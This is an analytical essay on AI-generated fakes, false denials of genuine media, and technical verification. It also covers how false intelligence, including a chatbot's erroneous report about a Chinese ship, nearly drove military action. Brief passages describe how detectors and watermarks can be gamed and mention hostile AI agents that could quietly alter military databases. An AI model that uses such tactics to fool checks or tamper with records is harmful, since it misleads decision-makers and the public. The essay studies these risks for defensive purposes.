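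A newer experiment found that false denials worked against video too. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports that in early 2024, 182 German-speaking adults, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They read that the politician was allegedly drunk, then either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false denial rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7, against 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

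That gap probably overstates the dividend, because everyone in the experiment read some response. An apology for being drunk confirms the accusation, so the lower ratings may come from the admission itself. The researchers' analysis supports this, since doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference (0.20 of 1.22 points). Even after the false denial, the average viewer of one clip was roughly undecided about whether it was real. Grohmann and colleagues had chosen politicians whom their participants didn't know, whereas people at war know their leaders and have strong feelings about them.

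### Real and fabricated recordings in Sudan

Sudan's civil war offers some evidence about people who have taken sides. Since April 2023, the national army under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* compared comments on two X posts, one with a fabricated recording and one that dismissed a genuine recording as AI-made.

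In March 2024, Jonny Gould, a news presenter from outside Sudan, posted the fabricated recording, which he said was al-Burhan discussing an attack on civilians and ordering soldiers to occupy their homes. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports found that AI had generated the recording. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust and 9.4 per cent expressed trust.

The 82.1 per cent figure for distrust overstates how many people saw through the fake. Only 10.3 per cent of the reasons the study counted concerned fakery. The most common reason, at 37 per cent, was distrust of Gould, whom commenters accused of serving one side or of spreading Israeli propaganda. Another 16.4 per cent came from people who accepted the recording, or at least did not question it, and argued that the general's orders made sense. The study counted them as distrustful because they rejected Gould's account.

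In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement claiming that opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of him and two others giving embarrassing opinions about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Investigators found that the recording was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91.4 per cent rejected his claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it.

Here 35.2 per cent of the reasons commenters gave were that AI could not have made the recording. They mentioned its inside jokes, its local slang and the moments when two people spoke at once. Others said Ardol's character was already well known, or that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. The argument about AI's limits was sensible in 2023 but gets weaker with each generation of tools. The argument from character will last longer, but it would work just as well against an innocent person with a bad reputation.

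Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and dismissed new footage of him as AI-generated. Others suggested a twin or a humanoid robot. Well-known politicians repeated the rumour, although deepfake detectors did not support it. In a later survey by Beam Reports, 52.6 per cent of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after his supposed death thought it was real. The rest distrusted it or were unsure. A third of the 557 people who answered a separate question said the news of his death had made them happy.

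People seem to have rejected Ardol's denial and accepted the one about Hemedti because in both cases this fit what they already thought of the man. The study draws a similar conclusion, but its evidence is thin. It covers only two posts and their most-liked comments, excluding those with profanity. People who comment on politics are probably more partisan than those who only read, and X's algorithm determined who saw each post. Classifying a comment also meant guessing what its writer believed. Most Sudanese took part in neither discussion, so the percentages may not reflect their views.

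The same recording can also produce both errors. In March 2024 someone used AI to fabricate a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. It first circulated as an acknowledged fake, but other people later shared it as real, and national television promoted it.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 168 deaths. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, recorded at least 157, the great majority of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Revolutionary Guards.

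On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. They link to a 3 March post on X by the journalist Malachy Browne as confirmation that the photograph was authentic, so verification took about a day.

Another false denial spread in India. On 3 March a lawyer and influencer who supports the governing party wrote that the picture showed Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic. His post got more than 600,000 views, and the next day he said the same of a second photograph of the site. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, traced the first picture to Araghchi and to a copy that Reuters had published on 2 March. It then used Google Maps to match the ground in the embassy's pictures to Minab's cemetery.

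The people who dismissed the photograph, none of them officials, had learned to doubt the Iranian state because for decades it had called evidence of its own violence a foreign fabrication. IranWire, an independent news site, also asked why state agencies had used AI-generated images on the first day of reporting the attack, and why there seemed to be far fewer graves than reported deaths.

Fake images of the funerals also circulated. Full Fact debunked an image, shared by a British MP, of people leaning over body bags, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn examined a funeral picture in which the framed photographs beside two bodies were identical. Whoever made such pictures may have wanted to draw attention to a real massacre, but they gave sceptics a reason to doubt the real photographs. Officials and sympathisers therefore have a strong interest in keeping AI images out of coverage of real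 atrocities.

The genuine photograph showed that workers had dug those graves in that cemetery, but not how many children had died or who had fired the missiles. Airwars worked through dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees to identify the victims by name, and was still updating its record in October.

### Whether technical proof can settle a dispute in hours

A technical test could in principle have answered the Minab sceptics within minutes. There are three kinds of test, and each gives a different sort of evidence.

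A *watermark* is a hidden signal that an AI tool adds to whatever it generates. It is most useful for exposing fakes. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* found the SynthID watermark in a supposed tribute to the Minab children, which showed that the image came from OpenAI's tools. Many generators add no watermark, so the absence of one is weak evidence that an image is real, and checkers could not have used it to show that the photograph of the graves was real. A watermark could even support a false denial, because someone could run a genuine photograph through an AI editing tool and present the watermarked copy as proof that the original was fake.

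A *detector* is software that looks for statistical traces of AI in a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that detectors wrongly flag genuine phone footage and lose accuracy with each new generation of AI models. It illustrates the effect of these weaknesses with hypothetical detectors that catch 70 or 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine recordings. There seem to be no published error rates for footage from war zones, where clips are often short, shaky and compressed several times by messaging apps.

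Even the better of those imaginary detectors would be unreliable where fakes are rare, as they still were in Sudan. Among 1,000 clips of which 20 are fake, it would flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine clips, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged clips would be genuine. If 200 of the clips were fake, it would flag 180 fakes and 40 genuine clips, so about 18 per cent of the flagged clips would be genuine. A government that wants to discredit a real video can also try several detectors and publish the result it likes. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine clips, and their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will flag the video.

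A *provenance record* helps to show that a recording is real. The main system is Content Credentials, a standard that technology companies and news organisations developed together. A camera attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file when it takes a picture, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. If someone alters the file without adding an entry, the signature no longer matches, and anyone can check this in seconds.

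Few witnesses in a war have such a camera. Google's Pixel 10 phones sign the pictures from their camera app, but most older and cheaper phones don't. Many platforms and messaging apps remove the signed record from uploaded files. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. A signature also can't show that a scene wasn't staged, and the bodies in the car at Donetsk would have looked the same in a signed picture.

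Wider use of signatures could make things worse for people who can't sign. Suppose a fifth of all clips are fake and fakes never carry a signature.

| Share of genuine clips with a signature | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| Nine in ten | 71% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this effect as a penalty for not signing. The penalty is fair for a president's press office, which can buy cameras that sign their footage, but very unfair to a parent in Minab or a shopkeeper in Darfur with an old phone. Viewers should consider how common signing cameras are where the clip was filmed, but those watching from abroad will probably judge it by what is normal at home. Some witnesses will also have good reason not to sign, because a record of when and where they filmed could identify them to the forces they filmed.

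*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* rates the feasibility of technical measures in Sudan as low and recommends detectors that can handle the Sudanese dialect. Some users there asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether an image was real. In the study, Beam Reports said that people keep accusing fact-checkers of bias, so even a correct detector result would have to come from someone they trust.

The quickest reliable way to verify a photograph like the one from Minab is still to match it to a known place and to other pictures of the same scene. The Iranian embassy in India made this easier by posting four photographs of the burial site. Officials who expect doubt could also release the original files, exact coordinates and time with the first picture, and let outside journalists visit the site the same day.

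## Correcting false intelligence before commanders act

People who can order a strike have better ways to check a claim than people on X. They can radio a ship, telephone a radar station or look at satellite pictures that the public never sees. But they may have only minutes, and the false claim may be in a secret document that outside fact-checkers can't see, so someone inside the organisation has to find the mistake.

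### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

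The mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026), that intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format.

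The chatbot produced the false evidence by mistake, and nothing in the reporting suggests that the analyst knew. For a commander reading the document, though, the effect was much like that of a good forgery, because the false claim appeared in a form he had learned to trust.

Everything known about the operation comes from unnamed people. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), four people told CNN about the false report and the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

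CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a guess about what China would have done. In a partly similar case in 1993, American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. Armed troops boarding a ship during a war would have been more dangerous than a search in port, so the source may have been right.

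The Pentagon did not answer CNN. A defence official declined to comment to the Daily Beast on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, according to Ornedo (2026) in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. This is standing policy, so the reply is not evidence either way. US Central Command did not immediately respond, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

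Three Democratic senators then called for inspectors general to investigate (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). In October, two senior House Democrats cited the near miss with the ship when they asked the White House for a briefing (Wilkinson, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, 2026). Both letters rely on press reports, so they don't independently confirm the story.

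It also isn't clear why officials took the second look. If the rules require one before any boarding, the procedure worked, though very late. If somebody just had a bad feeling about the document, the military was lucky. Investigators should settle this first, because it determines whether officials would catch the same mistake next time.

### Six minutes in November 1979

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War also came from inside the warning system. Shortly before 11 a.m. Washington time on 9 November 1979, screens showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack at the Pentagon, at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, and at the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. The exercise's designers had meant it to look like a real attack, so nothing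 on the screens showed that it was simulated.

Senior officers held an emergency conference call to decide whether the threat was real. They contacted the radar stations directly and checked data from early-warning satellites. Neither had detected any missiles. After about six minutes, the officers concluded that there was no attack.

By then, ten fighters had taken off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without President Jimmy Carter. Crews in underground missile launch centres had received a preliminary warning, and air traffic controllers had told airliners that they might have to land. Commanders could reverse all these steps, but six minutes was more than half the time that a missile from a submarine near the coast might have taken to reach Washington.

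The 1979 alert is often linked to a story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who supposedly got a call at 3 a.m. about 2,200 incoming missiles and was about to wake the president when a second call cancelled the alarm. The time doesn't fit, so the story, if accurate, more likely belongs to one of two false alarms in June 1980 caused by a faulty computer chip. In those, the missile count on the screens kept jumping and differed between command posts, which made officers suspect a fault. The 1979 training data contained no such clue, and only the other sensors could show that it was false.

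NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site so that exercise data could not reach the live system. Marshall Shulman, an adviser to the secretary of state, wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Other sensors, doubt and delay

Evidence from a separate source can be decisive. Suppose an officer in 1979 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the attack was real, and suppose that radar would miss a mass attack one time in a hundred. If the radar stations detected nothing, the chance would fall to about one in 900. If equally reliable satellites also detected nothing, it would fall to about one in 90,000. But the second figure holds only if the radar and satellites could not fail for the same reason. If both had sent their data through the computer with the training tape, the satellite reading would have added no further evidence.

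AI makes that kind of hidden link between reports more likely. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody is left to notice their errors. If a second analyst had put the ship's manifest into the same chatbot, the chatbot might well have made the same mistake, and a commander would have seen two matching reports.

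In both cases, someone also had the duty or the courage to doubt the warning, and the authority to stop what was happening. In 1979 the conference call existed for that purpose. Correct information is no use unless someone acts on it, as the strike on the school at Minab may show. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. If so, the correction was already in the files when the missiles hit. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first big AI project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that the military had let its corps of targeting specialists decline for two decades.

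Corrections also depend on how much time is available. Intercepting a ship takes hours, and the officials who stopped the boarding used nearly all of them. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had only minutes when it shot down an American jet in December 2024, after strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes what went wrong. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and two jets that were still flying appeared as "unknown". The crew did not realize that Link 16 and the system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed.

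| Incident | Source that could expose the mistake | What had happened before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Radars and satellites, both working | Fighters and the president's plane had taken off |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Shared positions and identification signals, both faulty | The ship had fired |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The intelligence behind the report | Aircraft were up and a boarding party was getting ready |

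Armed forces are trying to remove delay, for understandable reasons. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" military, partly to turn intelligence into action faster. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different AI tools, with no single standard for checking what they produce. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's AI, Claude, through a Palantir system called Maven during the war with Iran. Faster analysis does no harm if the boarding party still needs six hours to arrive and someone uses that time to check the intelligence, but it becomes dangerous if planners speed up every other step without also speeding up the checks.

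### A forgery sent through a trusted channel

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, has warned about deliberate deception. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported his remarks on 21 August, four weeks before CNN's story. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bradley said that AI hoaxes had reached his headquarters. Synthetic voices and cloned faces can now fool professionals, and he wants to protect military databases from hostile AI agents that could quietly change information from inside. Without knowing what the hoaxes were or how his staff caught them, we can conclude only that people are trying to deceive the command. The ship incident had already happened when Tucker's article appeared, and the analyst who caused it worked for Bradley's command.

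The checks that stopped the boarding might not have caught a deliberate fake. Officials examined how the report had been produced and traced it to a chatbot, a method that can catch mistakes in processing. If an enemy had forged the manifest itself, the analyst's work would have been sound, and the same checks would have led back to a convincing document. Officials would have needed evidence that the forger didn't control, such as satellite pictures of the ship being loaded or a source at the port.

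In October 2002, the US embassy in Rome received forged papers that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau soon suspected they were fake, but had no power to make the government drop the claim. The International Atomic Energy Agency received copies in February 2003 and told the UN Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office years earlier. The United States invaded Iraq 13 days after the agency's statement. The uranium was only one of many arguments for war, so an earlier correction might have changed nothing, but the case shows that a crude forgery can survive for months among professionals when the person who doubts it is too junior to stop its use.

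A phone call is harder to check than a document because the caller expects an immediate answer. On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. The newspaper Dawn reported that staff had put the call through without the usual checks and that Pakistan's air force went on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, then called Mukherjee, who told her he had not made the call.

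AI now lets impostors fake a face on a video call. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and he ended the call. A more patient impostor might have avoided the question that exposed the fake.

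Nuclear launch orders are well protected because they need codes, so a perfect imitation of the president's voice would not be enough. Ordinary calls and messages between officials have much weaker protection, although calling back on a known number takes only a minute and would have been enough in 2008. Calling back doesn't help against the tampering that worries Bradley, because an officer who checks the original record will find that it matches the fake. The defence against that is a separate copy of the record that an intruder can't reach.

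A deceiver can also attack the conditions that made the 1979 correction possible. The training data reached one computer but did not affect the radars. An enemy would try to plant supporting evidence in a second place, choose a moment when commanders already expected an attack, and give them a reason to hurry. The 1979 and 2026 corrections involved accidents, so they probably overstate how well the same checks would work against deliberate deception.

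Checks inside the military also can't help when a leader bypasses them. Wilkinson reports that the House Democrats' letter cites press accounts of President Trump spending hours with the chatbot Grok in December 2025. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. When a leader asks a chatbot directly, no analyst prepares the answer and no one else reviews it for mistakes.

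### Whether officers resist false reports better than volunteers

Most of the laboratory evidence on the continued influence of retracted claims comes from students and paid volunteers. There seems to be no published experiment in which serving officers or intelligence analysts received a false report, then a retraction, and then had to make a decision. Training may help, since analysts learn to grade their sources. But their work also involves constructing explanations, and people who have constructed an explanation for a false claim are especially slow to give it up.

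The evidence on deference to AI is a little better. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue from the theory of war, without testing the claim, that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer over one's own judgement, will lead commanders to defer to AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, but the middle group worryingly resembles officers who have had a chatbot at work for a year.

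Military crews have both accepted false readings from their instruments and misread correct ones. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the system classified it as an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's instruments correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members who believed they were under attack reported that it was diving. Nobody has measured how often people who command weapons defer to their instruments or hold to what they already believe.

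A secret report is easier to correct than a viral clip in one respect, because the military knows who received it and can send a recall notice to nearly all of them. What they believe afterwards is less certain. If the officers who read about the Chinese ship learned only that the nuclear parts were a mistake, and not what was in the hold, they were left with the same kind of gap as the students who read that the closet was empty. They may still give that ship, or its owner, extra scrutiny the next time it appears on a screen.

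## How false evidence could escalate a crisis

No deepfake is known to have started a war. The argument that one could has five premises, and all five must hold at once for a deepfake to cause *escalation*, a move by a party to a crisis to a higher level of threat or force.

1. A fake reaches a leader, or a public whose opinion limits what the leader can do.
2. They believe it before anyone has checked it.
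3. The belief makes them want force or fear an attack.
4. The correction comes late, doesn't reach them or doesn't convince them.
5. Somebody takes a step that the other side feels it has to answer.

Suppose that in a crisis the chances of these five events are 50, 30, 30, 40 and 20 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Their product is about 0.36 per cent, or one crisis in 280. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a similar product for the danger that a smaller war draws in great powers. It multiplies how often such wars occur by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody defuses it.

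Multiplying the chances like this can understate the danger, because they tend to rise together. Tension makes leaders quicker to believe a report of an attack, quicker to hit back and slower to trust a denial. If tension raised each of the five invented chances by half, the overall chance would be about 2.7 per cent, more than seven times the original figure.

### A nuclear threat that nobody had made

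In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story about Israel's defence minister. The headline quoted him as saying "we will destroy this country with a nuclear attack" if Pakistan sent ground troops to Syria, according to The Express Tribune's *Khawaja Asif directs nuclear threat at Israel after reading fake news* (2016). Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, answered on Twitter on Friday 23 December that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied to him on Saturday that the story was "totally fictitious", Ynetnews reported.

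The story was a poor fake. It attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left the ministry seven months earlier, and its first paragraph contradicted its headline, as Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out. Asif could have checked with his staff who Israel's defence minister was. Ali Sarwar Naqvi, a former Pakistani ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, criticised him for not verifying the source or consulting the foreign ministry, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*.

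A crude text reached a minister in a nuclear-armed state, who believed it and made a nuclear threat before the correction arrived. The exchange went no further, for reasons that had little to do with anyone's skill at spotting fakes. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis and had no forces facing each other, and the supposed threat depended on a deployment to Syria that Pakistan had not made. Asif also responded only with words. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* notes that he later wrote that Pakistan's weapons were a deterrent and that it wanted to live in peace, and that he deleted the threat. Israel knew what its minister had and hadn't said, and it had nothing to gain from the quarrel.

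NTI warns about a similar incident during a diplomatic crisis. If the invented threat had been attributed to India in the week after the Pahalgam killings, India's denial the next day would have come from a government that most Pakistanis distrusted, possibly after both armies had raised their alert levels.

### What leaders can check for themselves

How much a leader can check depends on what the fake shows. The Lincoln videos, like most fakes of military victories, could not fool their supposed victim. A fake is more dangerous when it shows something leaders can't easily inspect, such as an atrocity in territory the enemy holds, preparations behind the enemy's lines, or words the enemy's leader supposedly spoke. The invented Israeli threat was this last type.

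A false report in November 2022 shows how private intelligence can stop a false claim from escalating a crisis. On 15 November a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press (AP), relying on one anonymous American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, whose NATO allies have promised to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Poland put some units on higher alert. Within hours President Joe Biden said that the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day NATO and Poland said that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, and the AP withdrew its report. The report was mistaken rather than fabricated, but its claim was very dangerous. It did little harm because NATO was watching that airspace and could check the missile's path itself.

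Other governments have fewer sensors, and some leaders have fewer people around them who dare to object. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* notes that many leaders of new or aspiring nuclear powers head personalistic regimes, which constrain them less. Intelligence services can also pass on a false claim. In *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, Lin argues that AI-generated disinformation can shape early assessments because people can tailor it to the weaknesses of nuclear command and warning systems. The US military's near interception of a Chinese ship began with a chatbot's error in an official report.

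AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the usual scenarios in which AI starts a nuclear war require a leader to ask an AI whether to launch, or to have already handed it the decision, and that both are politically very unlikely. This is a good reply to people who fear a machine with launch authority, but it doesn't address the danger of fabricated evidence, where humans make every decision. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI need not launch a weapon or recommend a strike, because it can shape the information that reaches a fallible leader.

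### Public anger and the cost of backing down

A leader who knows that a video is fake may still come under pressure from voters who don't. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of such pressure in 1994. In his model, two states confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or hold out. A leader who backs down after holding out suffers a penalty at home, the *audience cost*, which grows as the confrontation goes on. Eventually the penalty is so large that both leaders would rather fight than back down.

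In Fearon's account, a public threat gives the opponent evidence of resolve because a leader who isn't prepared to fight will hesitate to risk audience costs, the domestic political penalties for backing down. A convincing fake can make restraint more politically damaging without either leader choosing this. The opponent may then mistake the pressure on the government for resolve.

Suppose a leader would lose 10 points of support by doing nothing and 25 by going to war, and so does nothing. A fake atrocity video then raises the loss from doing nothing to 35 points, so going to war would now lose less support. If a correction removes 63 per cent of the video's effect, as the warning did in the John Carter experiment, and every voter sees it, the loss from doing nothing falls to about 19 points and the leader can hold back. If only 30 per cent of voters see it, that loss is still about 30 points,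 and going to war would still lose less support.

It is less clear how strongly public anger actually pushes leaders to carry out their threats. In an experiment Michael Tomz published in 2007, disapproval among Americans was about 16 percentage points higher for a president who made an empty threat than for one who stayed out altogether. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that this penalty shrinks when the president justifies backing down with new information, which an official correction would provide. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard also argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats so clear that they cannot back down. Public anger probably matters most to a leader who has already publicly promised to retaliate, and leaders can avoid making that promise by staying silent for a few hours.

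### Support for force after a false report

Few experiments examine false claims and military action, and none tests the whole sequence from one to the other. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports simultaneous experiments in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine in late 2022. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe false claims that favoured the Kremlin, mainly because of their effects in Russia and Ukraine, but did not change which side people supported. This suggests that a correction may not calm a hostile public, though people who choose a side for other reasons may not have been swayed much by the false claim either.

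False claims can also make a public less willing to confront an enemy. In American surveys during the same war, some emotionally charged Russian claims reduced support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine. A government may circulate a fake for this purpose, so a wartime fake does not necessarily push towards escalation.

Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults imagined a ground war with Iran. The United States could win the war, but a nuclear strike on a large city would end it sooner without further American deaths. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill two million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one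 or the other rose to 40 per cent.

None of this information was false within the scenario, and Slovic and Lin use the result to argue that accuracy alone won't make leaders give suffering its proper weight. The result also suggests that if people hardly distinguish 100,000 deaths from two million, their anger won't fall in proportion when an official corrects an invented death toll from thousands to hundreds. However, the experiment was about people a strike would kill, and people may respond differently to the number of victims they want to avenge.

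No published experiment seems to have shown people AI-made battlefield footage, measured their support for force, corrected the footage and then measured support again. Such a study would not be hard to design. It would need the three groups used in research on retracted claims and a question about retaliation. It could also recruit beyond paid volunteers. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports survey experiments with US military cadets on deniable attacks.

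### Fear of being struck first

A fake that shows preparations for an attack can escalate a crisis by creating fear. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war because each worries that the other, driven by the same worry, is about to attack.

Whether a fake can trigger a first strike depends on how much a country gains by going first. Suppose a war would cause it 100 units of damage if the enemy struck first and 80 if it struck first itself. Striking first then makes sense only if its leaders think an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. If striking first would cut the damage to 20 units, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. A fake that raises the perceived chance of attack from 5 to 40 per cent would lead the country to strike in the second case but not in the first. A denial that removed half of that increase would still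 leave the perceived chance at 22.5 per cent, above the second threshold. Missiles that an enemy can't destroy in a first strike, such as those on submarines, reduce the gain from going first, so they protect a country against fakes as well as attacks.

War games give some support to the more hopeful view that uncertainty makes leaders cautious. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes games in which 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether each side could hack the other's nuclear command systems. Players who knew their own systems might be vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were confident in their own hacking tools behaved more worryingly, attacking the other side's forces more aggressively. Fear of vulnerability also led some players to hand launch authority to lower commanders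 or to machines, which is dangerous if a fake later reaches those commanders.

The game concerned cyber weapons, and players who doubt that their systems work may react differently from players who have just seen footage of a burning city. Other exercises produce even less measurable evidence. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes a series of nuclear crisis exercises that the organisers designed for learning, not to produce replicable results.

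The one exercise that put AI-made media in front of military players came from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection software. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* describes deepfakes that included an order to attack an invented country, Valkenvania. Reality Defender attributes the players' poor decisions to the combination of deepfakes and time pressure, and concludes that armed forces need automated detection. That explanation is plausible, since time pressure makes most judgements worse, but a vendor's exercise is weak evidence of how often officers would obey a forged order.

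Doubt has stopped at least one false alarm. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer warning of American missiles was false. He doubted the warning partly because it showed only a few missiles. A forger who knew this would show more missiles to make a false warning more convincing.

### Corrections that fail to stop the next step

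In August 1964 a correction reached Washington before the United States retaliated against North Vietnam, but it did not prevent the retaliation. On the night of the 4th, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. Hours later the patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful. He suggested that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain the reports, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. Later he sounded surer that there had been an attack. President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliation on television that evening, Washington time, about ten hours after Herrick cabled his doubts. Three days later Congress authorised him to use force, with only two votes against. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, eventually concluded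 that the attack had never happened.

North Vietnamese boats really had attacked one of the destroyers two days before, and Johnson was already considering air strikes, so it is hard to tell how much the false report caused. He might have ordered the strikes a few weeks later without it. The same difficulty arises in other crises, because leaders who want to escalate will accept weak evidence and ignore corrections, while leaders who don't will look for a reason to wait. Fakes probably make the most difference to leaders who are undecided and short of time.

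Repeated fakes can also damage trust between the parties, even when nobody believes them for long. Kempkey and colleagues argue that synthetic media erode the shared knowledge on which crisis communication depends. In a doctoral dissertation, Cantrell (2024) proposes a slower process, in which one state uses disinformation to polarise another's public and the polarised country then has trouble making promises that others believe. An opponent might refuse a ceasefire, for example, because it expects the next government to abandon it. Cantrell tested the link from disinformation to polarisation in a survey experiment, but the link from polarisation to failed agreements remains theoretical. Cantrell also suggests that researchers may underestimate the effects of disinformation by looking only at whether people believe it.

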